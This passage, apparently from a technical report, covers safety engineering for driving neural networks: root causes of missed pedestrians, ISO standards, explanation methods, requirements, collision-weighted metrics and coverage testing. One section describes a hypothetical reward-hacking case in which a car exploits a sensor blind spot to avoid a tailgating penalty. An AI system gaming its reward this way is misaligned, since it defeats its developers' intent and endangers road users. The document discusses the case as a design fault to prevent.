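Their most useful example concerns a repair that backfires. A camera misses 5.5% of objects overall but, by the probabilities in their tables, only about 4.8% in bright scenes. An engineer might therefore brighten every image before it reaches the network. But bright scenes are mostly sunny ones, and sunny weather is easier for the camera anyway. Making every scene bright while leaving the weather as it is gives

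0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

for sun, rain and snow in turn. Under their model of a brightening filter, the overall miss rate rises to 5.66%, while a filter that shifts images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small, but an engineer who relied on the correlation would have made the camera worse.

The lidar model in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) also learns its probabilities from data. In all such models, people still have to think of the conditions first. The diagram shows the network as one box with a measured miss rate for each combination of conditions, but it doesn't show what inside the network causes that rate.

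### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), has separate subclauses on the cause-and-effect chain behind an AI error, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by safety impact. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a presentation from Continental, describes one such chain. A triggering event such as snow combines with a network's poor generalisation to produce a wrong output, which leads to an unsafe control action and then to a hazard. In the earlier low-sun example, the sun is the trigger and the gap in the training images is the weakness. Neither causes the error alone, so a developer can break the chain by adding the missing images or by keeping the function off in low sun.

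The specification also has a clause on safety analysis of the AI system. Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on QM components summarises its aims as finding faults and AI errors that could violate a safety requirement, analysing their causes, and supporting measures against them. The paper lists six techniques: FTA, FMEA, STPA, HAZOP, event trees (which follow the possible consequences of an initial event) and Bayesian networks. None of the six was invented for neural networks. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) describes the list as open and says that teams may adapt the techniques. Ansys' own tools treat the AI component as a black box in these analyses, so an engineer could use the tools to follow the clause without ever looking inside the network.

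A separate safety analysis covers the requirements, design and implementation of a data set. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues show how established techniques apply to data sets. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "no" may notice that the data contains no pedestrians at night. A fault tree can trace a collision to a shortage of pedestrian examples, but only for a hazard that someone has already identified. FMEA gives the most detail but may miss interactions between defects, such as when a rare type of pedestrian is also badly labelled.

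They also rated well-known data sets on nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800, judging by what the publications document. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used collections of real driving data, all had explicit evidence of integrity and traceability but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. KITTI had partial evidence that its training and test data are independent, and the other two had none. The data may be better than its documentation, but an engineer investigating why a system missed a pedestrian could not use these publications to rule out a gap in the data.

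### Finding groups of inputs with high error

ML-specific methods look for what the errors a network has made have in common. In error-group discovery, developers run the network on labelled test images and record its misses and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each image. A clustering program groups images with similar activations, which are images the network processes similarly, and ranks the groups by miss rate. A person then looks at the group with the highest miss rate and tries to describe what it contains.

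Suppose the example network misses 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrian appearances in a test. The program finds a group of 200 appearances, 120 of them missed, and a developer sees that the group shows people pushing bicycles at dusk. Even if new training images eliminated all 120 misses and changed nothing else, the overall miss rate would fall only from 10% to 8.8%, and the other 880 misses would still be unexplained.

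Some of the groups that a search finds have high miss rates only by chance. If every appearance had the same 10% chance of a miss, and a program examined 1,000 separate groups of 20, about 11 groups would have a miss rate of 30% or more. Developers should therefore collect new images of the suspected kind and measure the miss rate again before acting on it.

ISO 21448 lists scenario factors that can limit perception, but the list is not exhaustive and comes with no concrete method for extending it. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) combines a Bayesian network with hypothesis tests that pick out the relevant scenes, to identify triggering conditions that nobody has listed.

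*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns fuzzy rules from records of a model's behaviour. The rules describe the operating conditions in which the model is reliable, and they allow a condition to hold to a degree, as in "if the scene is fairly dark". Safety engineers can read these rules, so they can dispute them or use them to limit where the function may run. However, rules about weather and lighting cannot capture a cause that nobody recorded, such as the pattern on a coat.

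### Explaining a single miss

Attribution maps, or heatmaps, colour an image according to how much each region affected the network's output. Schwalbe distinguishes white-box methods, which use the network's internal gradients, from black-box methods, which alter the image and watch the output. The simplest black-box method covers one patch at a time and computes

A_j = s(x) − s(x without patch j)

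where s is the network's score for a pedestrian at a given place in image x, and A_j is the contribution of patch j.

When a network misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to explain, so developers have to explain the low score it gave to the place where the person stood. Suppose the score was 0.3 and the network reports a pedestrian at 0.5 or above. If covering a bright shop window behind the person with a grey patch raises the score to 0.7, the window probably contributed to the miss. But a grey patch is unusual in a street scene, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself.

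Such a map can look sensible without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually computes. A map that highlights a pedestrian's outline looks plausible, but an edge-detection filter with no access to the network would highlight the same outline. One check is to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers. If the map barely changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Another check is to remove the regions that the map ranks highest and see whether the score changes more than it does after removing random regions.

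Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's output, not which features of those parts mattered. A highlighted patch over a pedestrian's legs could matter because of the legs' shape or the texture of the trousers. Schwalbe's references include work by Geirhos and colleagues showing that networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, were biased towards texture. A person looking at the heatmap would probably assume that shape mattered.

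Concept-based methods are meant to answer the second question. Developers collect images with and without a concept, such as a human head, and check whether a simple classifier can use the network's activations to tell the two sets apart. Schwalbe uses this to test the logical rule that wherever there is a head, there is a person. If the activations indicate a head but the network detects no person, the network has broken the rule. Developers then know that it missed the pedestrian after recognising the head, which is a much more specific diagnosis than "unsuitable parameters".

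A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the classifier may detect "head" in activations that the later layers ignore. Developers can test for this by shifting the activations in the direction of the concept and checking whether the pedestrian score changes. They are also limited to concepts they thought of, unless they have a program search for whatever the network has learned, and some of what it finds may match no concept that people have a name for.

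Schwalbe asks that any method used to produce safety evidence measure what the safety argument requires, be known to work, and be applied correctly. Heatmaps often fail the first requirement, because a safety argument requires evidence of how often the car will fail to detect people and under what conditions, whereas a heatmap concerns one image. Heatmaps are better used to suggest a possible cause of failure, which developers then test on many images.

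### Tracing a miss to the training images

Since the parameters come from training data, a developer may want to know which images led to a given miss. The influence of training image i can be defined as

I_i = ℓ(f_θ₋ᵢ(x), y) − ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

where x is the missed image, y its correct marks, ℓ the loss, θ the actual parameters and θ₋ᵢ the parameters that training would have produced without image i. A negative value means that the network would have done better on the missed pedestrian without that image. A wrongly labelled picture of a similar person might have this effect.

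Computing exactly how much each training image contributed to a missed pedestrian takes one new training run per image. With 100,000 images and a day per run, that is 274 years. Practical methods instead estimate the influence from gradients, assuming that leaving out one image shifts the parameters only slightly. Developers can check the estimate by removing the images with the largest estimated contribution to the miss, retraining, and testing whether the model still misses the pedestrian. They need to retrain several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different misses if they start from different random parameters.

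Influence scores can only rank images that are in the training set, so they cannot identify missing images as the cause of a failure. This limitation matters a great deal for driving. If the example network misses people in low sun because its training set has hardly any images with low sun, the HAZOP question about what is missing from the data set is more suitable, though cruder, because it addresses that cause directly.

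### Errors that move after retraining

After using both families of methods on the example network, an engineer still doesn't have a complete list of the reasons it misses people, and nobody knows how many are missing from the list. The FMEA lists every kind of wrong output and its effect, but not its cause. Error groups, heatmaps and influence scores suggest possible causes, but only for errors that turned up in a test, and many of these causes are correlations, like the one between brightness and missed objects.

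Retraining a network to fix a fault can change every parameter, whereas replacing a faulty connector leaves the rest of the car as it was. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified, although they do not test this.

Retraining can reduce a network's total misses while causing it to miss people it previously detected. If the retrained example network misses 900 of the 10,000 test appearances instead of 1,000, it might have fixed 400 of the old misses and introduced 300 new ones. The totals don't show this, so developers have to compare the two networks pedestrian by pedestrian. The new misses may have different causes, and some may involve people directly in front of the car, whereas the old misses involved people on the pavement.

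## Requirements for a learned component

The retrained network detects 91% of pedestrian appearances and the old network detects 90%, but engineers can verify either one only against a written requirement. Both would meet a requirement of 90%, and only the retrained network would meet a requirement of 91%. If the requirement instead limits how often the network misses people directly in front of the car, the old network might be the only one to pass.

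### From safety goal to software unit

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how ISO 26262 refines requirements in steps. Hazard analysis produces safety goals, which are requirements on the whole vehicle. Engineers refine each goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements for hardware and software. Every requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal. Engineers check each new requirement against the one above it, and later test the software from single units up to the complete system. An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

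The safety goal for the example car might be that it stops in time for a pedestrian in its path. From 50 km/h it needs about 12 metres to stop at full braking. If the software waits for three frames to confirm a detection and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 7 metres before it starts to slow. The network must therefore begin to detect pedestrians in the path when they are at least 19 metres away.

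The next step is to specify each software unit, the smallest separately developed part of a program. ISO 26262 requires a description of the unit's behaviour that is detailed enough to implement. An engineer can write one for the unit that calculates how hard to brake, because the calculation is a formula. But the requirement for the neural network cannot be refined beyond "detect pedestrians", which is not detailed enough to implement.

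### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed which of the 75 software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition would work on a learned component. They assumed that developers use machine learning only inside individual units, so they concentrated on the 34 techniques that apply at that level. Testing at the limits of the permitted inputs carries over unchanged, because the tester does not need to know how the unit works. Fault injection, such as breaking links in the network, also carries over. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together, needs adapting. About 40% of the unit-level techniques, including the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no counterpart in a network. Most of the highly recommended techniques that do carry over belong to the lower ASILs, where they matter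 least.

They also recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end models, which have no separate unit to which engineers can assign a requirement on pedestrian detection. Even if an engineer found a part of the trained network that seemed to detect pedestrians, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it.

The 2018 report treats the lack of a specification and the inability to read the network as separate obstacles. It gives each verification or testing method a weight of one if the standard recommends it and two if the standard highly recommends it, then calculates what share of the total weight belongs to methods that remain usable.

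| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian network has no specification and is also unreadable. Salay and Czarnecki do not score this combination, but a method that works despite both problems must work despite either one, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can still be used. With a specification, almost all of the testing methods would be usable again, even if the network stayed unreadable.

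Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry, including Volvo's car and truck makers, and concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019) that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). This is a harsher judgment than that of Salay and colleagues, who counted most of the standard's unit-level techniques as usable, with or without adaptation. But the workshops concentrated on the same gaps that Salay and colleagues found. Participants did not know which accuracy measure belonged in a requirement, or whether they could treat a misclassification like a hardware failure, for which the standard sets numerical targets. They saw verifiable low-level requirements as one of the greatest challenges.

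Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on verifying systems with machine learning and found that none proposed a way to specify requirements. In their survey of 49 practitioners, only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify and validate learned functions. The survey dates from 2017 and its respondents came largely through the project's contacts, so it is weak evidence about the industry today. ISO/PAS 8800 has since provided a framework for AI requirements, but it doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian.

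### The pedestrian problem

Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki try describing a pedestrian as an upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. This description should be sufficient, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose head is behind a parked van. It also relies on "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to define in pixels.

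A necessary condition is easier to find. One suggestion is that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, which software could use to filter out false alarms. But a camera system calculates height from apparent size and estimated distance. If the example car estimates that a 1.8-metre adult is 15 metres away when the true distance is 10 metres, it calculates a height of 2.7 metres and the filter discards a real person.

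Another partial specification describes changes that should make no difference. If F is the classifier, I an image and g a change such as moving the picture one pixel to the right, the requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image I. The same form can cover snow or a change in lighting. Engineers can test it without defining a pedestrian, and for some networks and some changes they can attempt a mathematical proof. However, a network that never detects anyone also meets this requirement perfectly.

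Sometimes a team can avoid the problem by writing a broader requirement. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use machine learning only if they cannot specify the function completely. The requirement "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" covers every pedestrian, and conventional software can meet it with radar or lidar. The example car would need an additional sensor, and it might brake hard for a cardboard box with another car close behind. The broader requirement also fails if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

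### A formal rule for planning

Planning is easier to specify than perception because distances and speeds describe much of what matters. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It could still be in one, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from hitting it.

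For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max{ 0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max) }

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a_acc is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

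The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, in the worst case while still accelerating. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres,

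or about two seconds of driving.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous moments that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car neither brakes harder than b_max nor reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also applies formal verification to the following-distance rules.

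The required gap depends heavily on the chosen values. Assuming that the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 reduces the gap to 12.8 metres, but the guarantee then fails on a wet road where the car cannot brake that hard. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly increases the gap to 65.4 metres, which impedes traffic. The paper leaves the values to regulators because they determine what drivers may reasonably assume about one another.

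Engineers can check the gap a learned planner chooses against the rule without understanding the network. But the calculation needs correct speeds and distances. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the formula gives 35.1 metres, 5 metres too short. If perception misses the front car altogether, there is no gap to calculate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. The planning rule is therefore safe only if perception meets a requirement that RSS does not define.

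### Data sets as partial specifications

Machine learning uses labelled examples in place of the missing definition of a pedestrian. Each labelled image specifies the correct output for one input, so 100,000 images cover 100,000 inputs, while a conventional requirement can cover infinitely many. Salay and Czarnecki add that training does not replace verification, because training adjusts the network to fit those same images.

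They would therefore require both the strongest partial description of behaviour that engineers can write and a specification of the data. Reviewers would check that the two documents together adequately cover the situations the software will meet. For the example car, the data specification might set minimum numbers of wheelchair users and of people at dusk, at distances of 19 metres or more. In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024) describe a published process of this kind, which matches data sets to the operational design domain. They note that it leaves out the choice of model and is not a full approach to functional safety.

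The labelling instructions are also part of the specification, even if nobody calls them that. If they exclude anyone who is more than 80% hidden, and a network ignores a child whose head is just visible above a car bonnet, its behaviour is consistent with the training data.

### Scores that count every pedestrian equally

Developers usually state what they expect of a detector as a score on labelled test data. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence thresholds. Mirzarazi and colleagues argue that counts of correct and false detections are a more practical guide to the safety risks of a deep network than elaborate risk calculations, but plain counts can rank the more dangerous of two detectors higher.

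Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them within the car's stopping distance.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Found within stopping distance | 70 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Found elsewhere | 880 of 900 | 801 of 900 |
| Total recall | 95% | 90% |

A developer who looks only at total recall will choose A, even though A misses 30 of the people for whom the car should already be braking and B misses only one. B also misses 99 people further away, but the car may have time to detect them in later frames.

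A weighted recall gives each pedestrian i a weight w_i for danger:

R_w = (sum of w_i over the pedestrians found) / (sum of w_i over all pedestrians)

If pedestrians within stopping distance have a weight of 10 and all others have a weight of 1, detector A scores 83% and detector B scores 94%. B scores higher when the near pedestrians count more than about 2.7 times as much as the others. Few people would choose a smaller ratio here, but if the results were closer, the choice of weights could decide which detector goes into the car.

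*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) avoids that choice by reporting separate figures for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision and those that could collide. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) instead calculates the weights from an object's distance, how close it will come and how soon. *EPSM* (2025) also considers how severe the collision would be. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) builds similar weights into training, which penalizes the network more for missing a nearby pedestrian than for missing a distant one.

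Recall does not count false alarms, so a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would score 100%. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) therefore pairs a safety-weighted recall with a weighted precision.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express danger in physical units instead. They score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have demanded at any moment while the detector was missing it. For a stationary object straight ahead, their equations reduce to

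a = v² / (2·(R − v·t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the delay before braking starts. With their delay of 0.3 seconds, the example car needs 3.7 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 30 metres away. If the network misses that person until the distance is 20 metres, about seven frames later, the car needs 6.1 m/s². Below about 16 metres it needs more than the 8 m/s² its brakes can deliver. The score therefore also reflects how long a miss lasts.

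Kaul and colleagues score false alarms by adding up the speed the car would lose. One detector reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds, which would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. On two public data sets of real driving, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's danger thresholds. Those percentages depend on the thresholds, and the paper recommends using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to replace tests in which the car reacts to what it detects.

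### Whether the scores predict collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether detection scores predict crashes. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved a version of each after 36 hours and another after 72. They then ran each of the 16 versions with the same planner on the same 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

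| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |

The nuScenes score combines a form of average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The last row comes from a planner-centric measure, which compares the path planned from the detector's output with the path planned from the true objects. In theory, this measure should ignore harmless errors, but in the simulator it was the weakest of the four predictors. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) reports that untrained people agreed with a different planner-centric measure more often than with standard detection scores.

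Weighting by distance improved the prediction of collisions, as the two-detector example suggests. But with only 16 detectors, a 95% confidence interval around 0.903 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.97, which includes both 0.955 and 0.770. Two versions of one design are also not fully independent. The half-trained versions widened the range of quality too, and predicting that a poor detector will crash more than a good one is easier than ranking two good ones. The experiment is decent evidence that detection scores are useful for rough comparisons, but weaker evidence for any particular weighting. Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might depend on different objects.

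Good detectors cause so few collisions that it is difficult to compare them by collision counts. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a method that uses the planner to find where a hypothetical object would change its decision, and runs the detector there. In 465 simulated drives, the method had 2 preventable collisions, against 5 to 8 for the alternatives. If two systems were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The method also missed the fewest times when the car needed to brake, and its advantage over two of the alternatives was statistically significant. The paper claims a finding about braking behaviour, not about driving safety.

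### Objectives that reward the wrong behaviour

The score that a learned planner is trained to improve is also a requirement. If that score differs from what the developers want, better training can produce worse driving. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* treats value alignment, which is meant to prevent this, as part of validation, because a planner can meet its objective even when the objective is wrong.

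In the extreme case, called reward hacking, a program collects its reward without doing the intended job. Salay and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which developers penalise a car for driving too close to others, and the car learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it does not register how close it is.

Suppose the reward is one point per metre travelled, minus 100 points for every second in which the sensors detect an unsafe gap. In dense traffic, a car that keeps a safe gap has to slow down repeatedly as others cut in, and averages 18 points a second. Tailgating at 20 m/s earns 20 − 100 = −80 points a second. But if the sensors fail to detect the car in front at very short distances, tailgating that closely earns 20 points a second, more than safe driving. Developers who anticipate this loophole can close it by training in a simulator and calculating the penalty from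 the true gap.

Salay and colleagues trace such behaviour to a fault in the reward function and conclude that it fits within ISO 26262's existing guidelines. Classifying the fault this way doesn't help anyone find it. Their example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real planners behave this way.

Simplified objectives are already in use. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a planner to choose speeds using a collision score. To calculate the score, the method moves the car along its predicted path for a fixed time and finds the smallest distance to any other road user. A distance of more than 1 metre counts as completely safe, less than 0.1 metres as a collision, and anything in between as partly safe. The fixed time is one second for two of the planners the paper extends.

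A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres in one second. If a pedestrian is standing 16 metres ahead, the score rates that speed as completely safe, because the car would still be 2.1 metres away after one second, outside the 1-metre limit. But with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 16.2 metres to stop. The paper uses two and four seconds in other set-ups, which removes this problem, and it reports no misbehaviour of this kind. The 1-metre limit is also the same for a parked car and a child on a scooter.

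### Imitating human drivers

Developers can avoid writing a reward by training a planner to copy recorded human driving. The recordings specify much that would be hard to write as rules, such as how to edge into a busy junction. They show what a driver did but not which alternatives would have been acceptable, and they contain few examples of recovering from mistakes that a competent driver would not make.

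The usual measure of success is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A planner that always goes left has an average squared error of ½·0² + ½·3² = 4.5. One that drives straight at the obstacle has an error of 1.5² = 2.25. If the planner can output only one path, the collision scores better on the training objective than passing on either side. Developers can let the planner propose several paths, but they then need another criterion to choose among them.

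Measuring error as distance from a recording also gives the same score to stopping a metre too early and a metre too late. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) notes that such measures often fail to capture safety or how road users respond to each other. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that they do not reliably correlate with driving scores in simulators where the car's actions affect what happens next.

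Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that drivers seem to be pursuing, rather than copying their actions, and trains the planner on that reward. According to *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, the method starts from behaviour that developers consider optimal, but ordinary driving often isn't optimal. If the recorded drivers follow one another at 20 metres when travelling at 20 m/s, the program will infer that a 20-metre gap is desirable. Under the RSS values used above, that gap is about half the safe distance. More recordings of the same drivers would only lead to the same inference, so the developers have to set the minimum distance themselves.

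## Coverage as a measure of testing

A requirement for the example network, such as finding 99% of the pedestrians within stopping distance, leaves open how much testing is enough. Software engineers usually settle this with a coverage measure. They list the items that tests should exercise, such as the lines of a program, and calculate

coverage = (items that at least one test exercises) / (all items on the list)

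Testers stop adding tests once coverage reaches an agreed level, often 100%. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that a measure needs for this purpose. Adding a test must never lower the coverage, the order of the tests must not matter, and the coverage must have a known maximum.

The stopping rule makes sense only if tests that exercise more of a program also find more of its faults. This is partly true of ordinary software, since a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. But larger test sets tend to have higher coverage, and they would find more faults anyway because they contain more tests. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies of ordinary programs that controlled for test set size. One found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault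 detection, and the other found a correlation only in some cases.

### Code coverage of a brake rule

Suppose the example car's software uses this simplified rule:

brake = (P or R) and M

P is true when the network reports a pedestrian in the current frame, R when it reported one in any of the previous five frames, and M when the car is moving. R keeps the brakes on when the network briefly stops detecting a pedestrian, as in the dusk scenario.

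Statement coverage is the share of program statements that the tests run. A single test with a pedestrian in front of the moving car runs the brake command, which is enough for 100%. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the car should not brake. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests achieve this:

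| Test | P | R | M | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Do not brake |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in P, tests 2 and 3 only in R, and tests 3 and 4 only in M. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, but MC/DC might need as few as 11 tests.

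If a programmer forgets R, the faulty program still passes tests 1 and 4, which together give full branch coverage. But it fails test 3, because it releases the brakes as soon as the network misses the pedestrian. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains MC/DC with a rule of the same form, and notes that aviation guidance relies on MC/DC for the most critical software. However, if the designers never thought of R, the program and its tests would both follow the rule "P and M", and the tests could reach 100% MC/DC without revealing the omission.

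Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how well the network itself has been tested. The code that runs a trained network multiplies numbers, adds them up and applies simple functions, in the same sequence for every image. Processing one picture of an empty road therefore runs practically every line. Replacing all the trained parameters with random numbers would leave the coverage unchanged, even though the network could no longer detect people.

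### Coverage of operating conditions

Engineers can count driving situations instead of lines of code. They describe the operational design domain with a list of attributes, such as light, rain, road type and pedestrians' clothing, and give each attribute a few values. They then collect the situations on the road or generate them in a simulator. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one test a minute, running them all would take more than 18 years.

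Pairwise testing requires only that every two values of different attributes occur together in at least one test. There are 45 pairs of attributes and 25 combinations of values for each, so the number of items is

45 × 25 = 1,125

Each test covers 45 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The reasoning behind such methods, as Sekhon (2019) explains in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, is that nearly all failures seem to come from interactions between a few parameters.

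A pedestrian detector may fail only when three or more conditions occur together, such as dusk, a wet road and a person pushing a bicycle. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, and a set of 40 tests can cover at most 40 of them.

Pairwise testing also assumes that one test is representative of its item. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) describes the corresponding assumption for code, that inputs which run the same part of a program either all fail or all succeed. This assumption does not hold for networks. The example network may detect one person at dusk in the rain and miss the next. If it misses 10% of pedestrians under some pair of conditions, testers need 29 independent examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

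The tests can cover only the attributes that people thought to list. Kim and colleagues describe an alternative called input domain coverage, which uses a second network to extract features from the images and then tests combinations of those features. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. But engineers may find it hard to relate the extracted features to the weather and roads in their operational design domain.

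### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, each of which produces one activation per image. Neuron coverage, which a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is

NC = (neurons whose activation exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses.

Sun and colleagues give the weights of a toy network that is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons:

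A1 = max(0, 4x + y), A2 = max(0, −2y), A3 = max(0, −x + y)

B1 = max(0, 2·A1 − 7·A2 + A3)

B2 = max(0, 3·A1 + 6·A2 − 5·A3)

B3 = max(0, −A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3)

Two tests produce these activations:

| Neuron | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 |
| A3 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 3 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 12 |
| B3 | 8 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0, the first test covers four of the six neurons, or 67%. The second adds A2 and B2, which brings coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 2, the same two tests cover only B1, B2 and B3, or 50%. Neither calculation depends on whether the network's final output was correct.

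Other measures use different items:

| Measure | Items to cover | Number of items in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | k equal sections of each neuron's activation range on the training data | 24 if k = 4 |
| Boundary coverage | The regions above and below that range | 12 |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | 9 |
| Surprise coverage | Sections on a scale of how far a test's activations differ from those on the training data | As many as the tester chooses |

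If B3's activation ranged from 0 to 12 in training and k is 4, the two tests reach only one of its four sections, since both produce a value of 8.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks as sign-sign coverage. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if both neurons change sign between the tests and no other neuron in the first one's layer does. Signs are taken before the network sets negative values to zero, and 0 counts as positive. A1, A2 and A3 all change sign between the two tests above, so the tests' sign-sign coverage is 0% even though their neuron coverage is 100%. Replacing the first test with x = 0.1, y = 0 lowers neuron coverage to five out of six, but the tests then cover two of the nine neuron pairs, A1–B1 and A1–B3.

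### Metamorphic testing

None of these measures determines whether an output is right, and labelling thousands of new images by hand is slow. Metamorphic testing gets round this with the kind of requirement discussed earlier, that a given change to an image should not change the output. For a network that steers, the test might be

|s(fog(I)) − s(I)| ≤ ε

where s is the steering angle, I the original image, fog(I) the same image with artificial fog, and ε a tolerance. Suppose ε is 2 degrees and the network steers 5 degrees to the left on the clear image. It passes if it steers 6 degrees to the left in fog and fails if it steers 12. Sun and colleagues list two tools that test driving networks with altered road images: DeepTest, which uses neuron coverage as a guide, and DeepRoad, which uses a generative network to make the images.

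As before, a network that is equally wrong on both images passes the test. The comparison must also suit the function being tested, because fog should make the car drive more slowly but should not change how it steers through a bend. For the example car, engineers would have to limit the density of the fog, since it should not count as a failure when a pedestrian detector misses someone the fog hides completely. Artificial rain may also lack the reflections of real rain and the droplets it leaves on the lens.

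DeepXplore avoids labelling in another way, by running several networks trained for the same task and flagging images on which they disagree. Sekhon found that this method missed errors shared by all the networks and flagged some correct outputs as errors.

### How easy full neuron coverage is

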